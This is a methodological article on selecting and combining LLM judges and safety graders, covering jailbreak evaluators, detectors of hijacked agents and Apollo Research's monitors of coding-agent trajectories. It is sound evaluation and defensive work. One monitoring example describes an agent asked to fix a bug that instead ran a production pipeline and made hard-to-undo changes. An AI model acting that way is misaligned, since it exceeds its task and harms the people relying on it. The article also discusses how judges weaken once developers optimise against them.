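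Setting every candidate to the same false positive rate removes differences that come only from the default threshold, such as some of the opposite leanings of the models in *Safety-Flag*. Doing this requires scores, so the yes-or-no verdicts from JailbreakBench aren't enough. The kind of score also matters. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, Chegini and colleagues found an average detection rate of 30.6 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate when they used answer probabilities, and 10.0 percent when they used the model's stated confidence. If a model states its confidence in a few round numbers, there are few places to put a threshold.

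Detection at a single low false positive rate is a noisy measure. A 1 percent limit allows seven false alarms on 750 harmless prompts and one on the 190 benign items in JailbreakBench, so a few odd prompts determine the threshold. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses a steadier measure, the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1 and 10 percent. It puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as the range from 1 to 10 percent.

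A team can also get a more reliable threshold from its own traffic without labelling much of it. If nearly all of 10,000 recent requests are harmless, reviewers can start with the highest-scoring request and work down until they have found 100 harmless ones. Using the score at that point as the threshold gives a false positive rate of about 1 percent. The team still needs a separate set of harmful requests to measure detection.

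For rare but severe harms, fixing the detection rate and comparing false alerts may make more sense. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) does this for detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879, set to catch 80 percent of attacks, raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 percent of cases were attacks. At an attack rate of 0.1 percent, it would raise an estimated 250 or so for every true one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many alerts the reviewers can read.

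### Choosing the best of several answers

Some systems generate several answers to a prompt and have a judge pick one. The choice depends only on how the judge ranks the answers to that prompt, so its threshold and its ability to distinguish easy prompts from hard ones have no effect.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider good enough. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for a random choice.

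Landesberg measures the benefit of using a judge as recovery:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random picks)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent, so using it gave about a fifth of the improvement possible with perfect choices. Much of its agreement with the reference came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the reference scores and 74 percent in GPT-5's. Knowing that all four answers to a prompt are poor doesn't help anyone choose among them. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied.

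Asking a grader which of two answers is better avoids most ties. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced the share of ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. The set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the recovery figures. The gain disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a fixed computing budget, where comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

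Landesberg then compared five judges on about 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation overstates how useful each judge is, but here it ranks them in the same order as recovery does. The correlation within prompts swaps the order of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini, the two closest judges. A team should therefore measure recovery directly instead of relying on either correlation.

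The test answers should be about as similar to one another as those the judge will see in use. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although it was no better at choosing between good answers. Recalibration does not fix weak ranking. For the five judges, a correction that never reversed the order of two scores raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent but left recovery almost unchanged.

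### Published benchmarks

A benchmark's results are comparable over time only if later researchers can run the same judge, which is why JailbreakBench preferred open weights. Repeatability can also limit the choice among closed models. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, left out reasoning models because of their cost and speed, and because many don't allow a temperature of zero, which makes their results harder to repeat.

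Choosing an open model can mean accepting lower accuracy. Dev and colleagues tested graders on answers from HarmBench, which three people had labelled for harm, giving each answer a total from 0 to 3. Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, was wrong by 34.6 percent of the scale on average. GPT-4.1, a closed model with the same kind of rubric, was wrong by 9.8 percent. This gap exceeds any reasonable tolerance, so it would have ruled out Prometheus however much the team valued open weights.

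Prometheus was built on a model from the Llama 2 generation, and open graders have improved since. Iris, for example, is open and licensed for commercial use. But Ovalle and colleagues compared it only with other open models, so their results don't show how much accuracy a team would now give up by requiring an open grader.

### Large volumes and the Apollo comparison

Cost matters most when a grader has to read long records of what AI agents did. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared 16 language models on 2,904 trajectories, which are complete records of a coding agent's work. The researchers had a language model insert five kinds of failure into real coding sessions: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and broader safety or security problems. Each of the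 16 models then rated the severity of the failure from 1 to 10.

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, and mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the reference score. The order is enough for a team that wants to read the 50 worst trajectories, but the distance matters if, say, every score above 8 triggers a review.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the trajectories best, with a correlation of 0.90, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 came close behind at 40 percent of the cost. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest absolute error of any single model but ranked the trajectories slightly less well than Opus 4.8. A team that wants a ranking and considers Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 nearly tied would choose Sonnet 5 because it costs less, while a team with a fixed review threshold might prefer GPT-5.5 because its absolute error is lower.

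| Recommended single judge | Price per trajectory | Price for 100,000 trajectories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with extended thinking | $0.04 | $4,000 |
| Sonnet 5, without it | $0.19 | $19,000 |
| Opus 4.8, with extended thinking | $0.42 | $42,000 |

Apollo Research advises against using about half of the 16 models as single judges, because another model was cheaper or better. Removing such models first simplifies the choice, since only the rest involve a tradeoff between price and quality. Extended thinking was worth paying for mainly in small models, where it raised the rank correlation by 0.06 to 0.09. For GPT-5.5, it added ten cents per trajectory and improved only the absolute error, by 0.05 points.

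The models also erred in different directions. In one trajectory, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and made changes that were hard to undo. The reference severity was 8, GPT-5.5 gave it a 7, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it a 5. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference severity was 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it a 7, while the two Claude models gave it a 3. With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would send both cases to a reviewer, and the Claude models would send neither. A threshold of 5 would separate the two cases for the Claude models, but no threshold would for GPT-5.5 because it gave both the same score. Two examples are too few to show which judge is better.

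The reference scores came from language models too, which is the main weakness of the study. A pipeline of several models, which was told what failure had been inserted, scored and reviewed each trajectory. The researchers adjusted the pipeline until it matched their own judgment in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. Even so, the study measured a judge's accuracy by its agreement with other models, so if the judge shared biases with some of them, their common mistakes would count as correct. Small differences between the leading judges are therefore weak evidence of which one people would agree with most.

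Apollo Research studied reviews that happen after the agent has finished, so a delay of half a minute was acceptable. The median review took about 20 seconds with Opus 4.7 and 36 with Gemini 3 Flash, though the researchers have little confidence in these timings. A filter that must act before the user sees an answer has to be much faster. Iris scores each item in a single pass without generating text, and used between about a half and a fourteenth as much computing per item as the models it was tested against. Llorente-Saguer's detector reads the internal activity of a model that is already running, which adds about 4 milliseconds.

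### Simplicity

The one-standard-error rule breaks ties by choosing the simplest model, and Dev and colleagues tested whether simple graders are also better. Their simplest method gives a model the task, the rubric and the answer in a single call. They compared it with more elaborate methods, including three that they also ran on HarmBench. DSPy, a software tool, searches for a better prompt using synthetic examples. Decomposition splits the rubric into weighted parts, and metaprompting has a language model rewrite the rubric first. These are the average errors on HarmBench, as a percentage of the scale:

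| Model | Single rubric | DSPy | Decomposition | Metaprompting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 46.9% | 23.5% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.8% | 19.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.4% | 11.6% | 21.8% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.3% | 15.3% | 38.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.6% | 14.9% | 25.1% | 43.7% |

The single rubric had the lowest error with every model. Only DSPy came close, and its error was within 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. For those two models, simplicity is a sensible tie-breaker, and the single rubric is simpler because it needs no synthetic data or search. It is also safer, since the search that barely changed GPT-4.1 mini's error raised GPT-4.1's almost fivefold. Dev and colleagues suspect that the search overfitted the synthetic examples.

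Simpler methods didn't always do best on the other three benchmarks. On 48 biology questions, having the model check each required item separately cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3 to 15.5 percent. This is a good reason to choose by simplicity only when graders are nearly tied. The five models tested, four of them from OpenAI, were older, so newer models may respond differently to the elaborate methods.

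A simple grader can have a long prompt. In *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), Apollo Research removed or shortened parts of a prompt of about 281 lines, using three models and 1,094 trajectories. The instructions on how to reason, the example and the rubric mattered most. A team that wants a simpler grader should probably cut extra calls and automatic rewriting before cutting these parts.

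### Using more than one grader

A team can also combine graders. In the comparison of 16 models, Apollo Research found that averaging the scores of different models consistently beat running one model several times. Two cheap models together often did better than one expensive model. The recommended cheap pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, cost $0.044 per trajectory, about a tenth of the price of Opus 4.8.

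Averaging repeated runs doesn't help if a model is consistently too lenient. A different model may be too strict on the same trajectory, in which case the two errors partly cancel. How much k judges gain depends on the correlation r between their errors. If each judge's errors have variance σ², then:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Adding a second judge reduces the typical error by 29 percent if the two judges' errors are independent. Apollo Research measured correlations of up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At 0.78, a second judge reduces the typical error by only 6 percent, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not reduce it by more than 12 percent in total. The best combinations all used models from different companies.

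The best combinations improved only slightly on Opus 4.8 alone, which had a rank correlation of 0.90. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as well raised it to 0.92. All three together cost $0.89 per trajectory, more than twice as much as Opus 4.8 alone. The researchers also picked the best combinations from the 120 pairs and 560 groups of three that sixteen models can form, and scored them on the same data. Part of the improvement is therefore probably due to chance (the winner's curse).

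Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. In the production-pipeline example, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both scored below the reference score of 8, and their average was 6. An averaged score also needs its own threshold, because averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

With yes-or-no verdicts, combining two judges mostly changes the direction of the errors. Flagging every JailbreakBench item that either Llama-3-70B or GPT-4 flagged would miss at most 6 harmful items but raise at least 22 false alarms. Flagging only the items that both flagged would raise at most 19 false alarms but miss at least 10 harmful items. Neither rule is guaranteed to make fewer total errors than Llama-3-70B alone.

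Two versions of the same model can differ enough that averaging their scores improves detection. Chegini and colleagues averaged QwQ-32B's scores with and without reasoning in a test of whether answers were faithful to a source text. On one dataset, detection at a 1 percent false positive rate was 70.6 percent with reasoning, 26.6 percent without it and 79.2 percent for the average. They tested averaging on factual errors, so a safety team would have to check that it also works for harmful content.

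Even inaccurate judges can be useful in a panel if the team has labels to calibrate it. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined judges that had each chosen the better of two answers, and weighted every verdict by the judge's accuracy on labelled examples:

weight = log( accuracy / (1 − accuracy) )

A judge that is right 70 percent of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30 percent of the time gets −0.85, which reverses its verdicts and makes them just as informative. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time contributes nothing. Li proves that if the judges' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, adding a judge never worsens the expected NLL or Brier score of the combined probability.

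Without further calibration, dropping weak judges worked better in practice than keeping the full panel. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs, the three most accurate judges were right 80.3 percent of the time, while the full panel of 38 was right 73.9 percent of the time. After Li recalibrated the combined scores on half of the labelled data, the full panel gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks than the top three or top five judges. On RewardBench 2, its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.006, against 0.013 for the top five. On another benchmark, the top ten judges did about as well as the full panel, which included two judges that were right less than half the time.

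The size of the improvement is hard to believe. The calibrated full panel had an NLL of about 0.016 on JudgeBench. Every error adds at least 0.69 to the total that NLL averages, so the panel could have been wrong on at most 2.3 percent of the pairs. Before calibration it was wrong on 26 percent, and rescaling a score rarely corrects so many verdicts. The proof is a good reason to try keeping weak judges, but a team should confirm the benefit on its own held-out labels.

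Keeping every judge also costs more, because a panel of 38 needs 38 verdicts per item. That may be affordable for a benchmark of a few hundred items but not for a filter on a million requests a day. For a published benchmark, results from a panel of closed models are also harder to reproduce than results from a single closed model, because they can't be repeated once any member of the panel changes or is withdrawn.

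## Carrying out the choice from start to finish

A team should make most of its decisions before it sees any scores, so that the results can't influence the rules. The whole choice takes eight steps:

1. Write down what the grader is for, the tolerance, the secondary criterion and what to do if that criterion also ends in a tie. If the team leaves any of these open, it can later settle them in favour of a candidate it already likes.
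2. Split the labelled items into one part for tuning prompts and thresholds, one for comparing accuracy and one for the secondary criterion. A grader looks better than it is on items that the team used to tune it. Related items have to stay together. The 859 responses that Maple and colleagues labelled came from only 15 original requests, so a random split would put versions of the same request in every part.
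3. Freeze each candidate, including its model version, prompt and threshold. Run all of them on every item outside the tuning part and save each verdict, because a paired comparison needs verdicts on individual items.
4. Have people reread the items on which the candidates disagree, without showing them the verdicts. A few wrong labels can decide a close comparison.
5. Calculate how far each candidate is behind the leader, with a paired interval, and keep those within the tolerance.
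6. Compare the remaining candidates on the secondary criterion, using the fresh items and an interval for each difference. Luck that helped a candidate get this far then doesn't help it again.
7. If the interval doesn't separate them, choose the cheapest or combine several. There is little reason to pay more for an advantage that may not exist.
8. Publish the results of every candidate along with the rule. Readers can then see how many candidates the team tried and whether another rule would have changed the outcome.

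If the secondary criterion is something like price or open weights, step 6 needs no labels, and the team can use the items meant for that step to compare accuracy instead.

The rereading in step 4 is enough to compare candidates, but it can bias the error rates. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with human labels on 600 examples and relabelled every disagreement blind. Such a check can only raise the measured agreement, because nobody rereads examples where the human and the evaluator made the same mistake. Rereading a random sample of the agreements as well would correct for this.

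The leaderboard's figures also show why step 8 should include both error rates. The evaluator agreed with the labels on 89.0 percent of examples, but it missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failed ones. These rates imply that about 41 percent of all examples were successful jailbreaks, while the evaluator flagged about 33 percent.

### An invented example

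All the numbers in this example are invented. A company wants a grader to check its chatbot's answers before users see them. Flagged answers go to human reviewers, so a miss is worse than a false alarm, but the company can't say by how much. It has five candidate graders that output only yes or no, and it has already tuned their prompts on older data.

The company has 600 labelled items, 240 of them harmful. It puts 300 in each half, with 120 harmful items in both. Before running anything, it sets a tolerance of two points, chooses the fewest misses as the secondary criterion and names the lowest price as the fallback. These are the results on the first half:

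| Grader | Misses, of 120 | False alarms, of 180 | Accuracy | Only A right / only this grader right | Points behind A (90% interval) | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 14 | 13 | 91.0% | – | – | yes |
| B | 8 | 21 | 90.3% | 15 / 13 | 0.7 (−2.2 to 3.6) | yes |
| C | 17 | 15 | 89.3% | 16 / 11 | 1.7 (−1.2 to 4.5) | yes |
| D | 10 | 32 | 86.0% | 27 / 12 | 5.0 (1.6 to 8.4) | no |
| E | 31 | 23 | 82.0% | 38 / 11 | 9.0 (5.3 to 12.7) | no |

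Graders A, B and C remain. The intervals show that this set could be wrong, since C may really be more than two points behind and D may be slightly less. The company accepts that risk because more labels would cost too much. It then looks at the second half:

| Grader | Misses, of 120 | False alarms, of 180 | Items flagged | Price per 1,000 items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 15 | 11 | 116 | $3.00 |
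| B | 7 | 23 | 136 | $2.00 |
| C | 16 | 15 | 119 | $0.50 |
| D | 11 | 30 | 139 | $0.40 |
| E | 29 | 25 | 116 | $0.10 |

B has the fewest misses. A missed 10 harmful items that B caught, and B missed 2 that A caught, so the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.039. C missed 11 that B caught, and B missed 2 that C caught, which gives a p-value of 0.022. Holm's correction for two comparisons raises both p-values to 0.045. The company chooses B, whose false negative rate is 6.7 percentage points lower than A's, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 12 points.

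The choice doesn't depend much on the tolerance, since the company would buy B at any tolerance from one point to just under five. At five points D would also qualify, and its 11 misses are too close to B's 7 for the test to distinguish them, so the company would buy D for its lower price. A few different verdicts could also have changed the choice. If B had also missed two items that both A and C caught, the p-values would have been 0.18 and 0.12, and the company would have bought C for its lower price.

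B's 7 misses in the second half probably make it look slightly better than it is, since B was chosen for having the fewest (the winner's curse). Its 8 misses in the first half are a fairer guide to how it will perform, because the company didn't use them to pick the winner.

### Picking the criterion after the fact

Suppose the company had waited for the second table before naming a criterion. Each of the three remaining graders could then have won:

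| Criterion | Winner |
|---|---|
| Fewest misses | B |
| Fewest false alarms | A |
| Flagged share closest to the true share | C |
| Lowest price | C |

Each of these criteria is easy to defend. Someone who preferred C could argue that the company needs realistic figures for its monthly safety report, and that C flagged 119 items on the second half, when 120 were harmful. But on the first half, A came closest with 119 and C flagged 118, so this criterion would have picked a different grader on each half. Choosing C would also have had serious consequences, because it missed 33 harmful answers over all 600 items, while B missed 15.

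Leaving the criterion open until the results are in also makes it easier for a favourite to win by luck. If three graders are equally good, a favourite named in advance has a one-in-three chance of winning on a single criterion. With three unrelated criteria to choose from, its chance of winning on at least one is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent.

Sometimes the results reveal a need nobody thought of. For example, the reviewers may not be able to keep up with B's false alarms. The company can change its criterion then, but it should say so in its report and test the new choice on items it hasn't used yet.

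### Selecting on one measure and reporting another

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) followed several of these steps in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. For each model, they tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments and chose one. They used the remaining 608 only for the final results.

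Their main published measure was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. With marks treated as numbers, it is:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between human and machine marks) / (average squared difference if the machine marks were shuffled)

They chose the prompts by root-mean-squared error instead, which is the square root of QWK's numerator. They said it was more stable on small samples and that they didn't want to optimise the measure they would report. QWK's denominator depends on how widely the marks are spread, which a few very low marks can change in a small sample. For example, all five of Cambridge's Third-class assignments happened to fall in the final test set, so they chose the prompts without any of them.

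Using a different measure protects the result only partly, because a prompt that lowers squared error will usually raise QWK too. The held-out assignments protect it much better. Squared error also rewards a cautious marker who stays near the average, as all three models did in the final test. When the human marks for two assignments were 10 points apart, the machine marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3 points.

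The researchers chose one prompt per model for all three universities, because it was too uncertain which prompt was best at each university. Only 27 assignments from Cambridge, 32 from Nottingham and 87 from Manchester Metropolitan had complete marks for every prompt and model. Prompts that ranked high at one university often ranked low at another, with rank correlations from −0.61 to 0.53. Gemini's best prompt overall had no marking rubric, while its best prompt at Cambridge included the full rubric.

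Pooling was sensible with so little data, but Manchester Metropolitan supplied 60 percent of the pooled assignments and so had the most influence on the choice. A safety team that pools several products or languages should check the chosen grader on each one afterwards.

The best model still depended on the university. By QWK, GPT-5.4 was the best single model at Cambridge (0.61), and Claude was best at Manchester Metropolitan (0.33) and Nottingham (0.41), although Gemini was best at Nottingham by average absolute error. A weighted average of all three models was never reliably better than the best single model, but it was close to the best at every university. Corsi and colleagues describe averaging as insurance against choosing the wrong model, which is a good reason to keep several graders after a tie. Averaging can't protect against mistakes the models share, and all three erred in the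 same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent.

### Choosing with only 30 cases

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) had far fewer labels for *VEILED-SH*, a benchmark that tests how AI systems respond to indirect expressions of distress and self-harm. Three peer supporters and three clinicians each labelled the same 30 cases. The researchers wanted an automated profile of each person that would label about 10,000 more prompts as that person would.

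They compared six methods by five-fold cross-validation, each time learning from 24 cases and testing on the other six. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. As a secondary check, they measured how much the labels from the three profiles in each group overlapped. Ideally, the profiles' labels would differ about as much as the people's did.

| Method | F1, peer supporters | Overlap | F1, clinicians | Overlap |
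|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy the most similar case | 0.520 | – | 0.514 | – |
| Instructions only | 0.632 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Instructions with examples | 0.639 | 0.734 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Automatically improved instructions | 0.623 | 0.796 | 0.604 | 0.639 |
| Memory of earlier labels | 0.659 | 0.581 | 0.704 | 0.560 |
| Memory, in two stages | 0.687 | 0.577 | 0.658 | 0.578 |
| The people themselves | – | 0.507 | – | 0.545 |

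The researchers required a method to beat simple copying by at least 0.03, with a bootstrap probability of improvement of at least 80 percent. They then chose two-stage memory for the peer supporters and one-stage memory for the clinicians. The 0.03 margin excluded none of the methods, since each beat copying by at least 0.086. Choosing between the memory methods was harder, because the leads were only 0.028 and 0.046 and favored different methods in the two groups. Thirty cases are too few to show that the groups need different methods.

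The two-step rule with a tolerance of 0.05 would have made the same choices. It would have kept both memory methods and the method with examples, then excluded the method with examples on overlap because its profiles were too alike. For the peer supporters, the two memory methods have almost the same overlap, at 0.577 and 0.581. Using the simpler one-stage method for both groups would have been just as reasonable. Tan and colleagues treat the resulting labels as stand-ins for human judgment. They removed the 30 cases from the benchmark, along with 18 prompts taken from the same original posts.

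Small samples also affected an earlier choice in the same project, when the researchers selected models to rewrite the posts for other settings. They excluded any model that changed the severity of the distress in more than 5 percent of its rewrites, then ranked the rest by quality. The published percentages suggest about 50 rewrites per model, so GPT-5.4 passed with two failures, while Grok 4.3 was excluded with three. An AI judge had found failure rates of 2 to 4 percent for the three chosen models, but when two of the researchers reviewed 270 later rewrites, they estimated a rate of 10.1 percent. That estimate includes cases where only one reviewer saw a failure, but it is still a good reason to check a choice again on new data.

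### Whether the JailbreakBench choice has lasted

A later comparison appears to reverse the JailbreakBench result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on JailbreakQR, a set of 400 labelled responses. JailbreakBench's evaluator had the lowest F1, at 81.2 percent, while HarmBench's reached 88.5 percent. In the 2024 test, F1 scores calculated from the reconstructed counts were 88.1 percent for the Llama-3-70B judge and 74.7 percent for HarmBench's. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

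However, Mu didn't run the Llama-3-70B judge. To compare methods fairly, the study used the same model, an uncensored Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, for every evaluator that needs a general language model. JailbreakBench's published prompt was therefore run on a model it wasn't written for. HarmBench's evaluator is a trained classifier, so it was run with its own model.

The underlying model can change the result greatly. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, on 330 labelled responses. It had an F1 of 37.5 percent running on GPT-4o mini. Mu measured 85.0 percent on the same responses with the Qwen model. The model may not be the only cause, because HarmBench's classifier also did better in Mu's test than in the one by Huang and colleagues, although both used the published version.

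The labels differed as well. JailbreakQR has a category for partly successful jailbreaks, and Mu counted these as successes. Under JailbreakBench's prompt, the judge should call an answer unsafe only if it clearly gives specific details. A judge that follows this instruction could label a vague, partly successful answer safe, which would count as a miss.

The mix of items in JailbreakQR also helped HarmBench's classifier. Chao and colleagues noticed that many of its false alarms in 2024 came from the 100 harmless XS-Test examples, which only resemble dangerous requests. JailbreakQR has no such examples, because all of its responses answer harmful questions, so the classifier could score better on it without having improved.

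Mu's comparison is useful to someone who plans to run these prompts on a similar Qwen model, but it is weak evidence against the 2024 choice. A proper test would run both original judges on new responses labeled according to the benchmark's definition of a jailbreak, including a reasonable number of harmless responses that resemble jailbreaks.

### When to choose again

A new version of the underlying model is the clearest reason to repeat the choice. Corsi and colleagues recommend new local tests whenever the model changes, and warn that a vendor can change it without notice. Rerunning the grader on a fixed set of saved items every month would reveal many such changes without new labels.

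A team should also recheck its choice when the material being graded changes. After Maple and colleagues had finalized their labelled set, MLCommons added two attacks that the set didn't cover. Maple and colleagues also found that the labels seemed to vary more with the AI system that wrote the response than with the person labelling it, so a grader chosen on answers from last year's models may do worse on this year's. MLCommons plans to measure its grader's errors again for each release and is designing a new grader.

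A policy change doesn't always require new labels. If MLCommons changed only the rule that turns its two scores into a verdict, it could apply the new rule to the old scores and compare the graders again. If it changed what a score means, people would have to relabel the items.

A judge can also become less reliable once developers optimise against it. Chao and colleagues don't allow attacks or defences submitted to JailbreakBench to use its Llama-3-70B judge, and they reserve the right to check suspicious entries by hand. MLCommons keeps its grader's models and prompts secret for the same reason, which makes its results harder for outsiders to reproduce. If attacks that the judge marks as successful begin to look harmless to human readers, the team should choose again with those attacks in the test set.

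When a promising new grader appears, the team can run it on the old items and compare its verdicts with the saved ones. The team should confirm any improvement on fresh items. For a public benchmark, it should also rescore old responses with the new grader, or readers may mistake the change of grader for a change in safety. JailbreakBench can do this because it archives the prompts and responses of submitted attacks.
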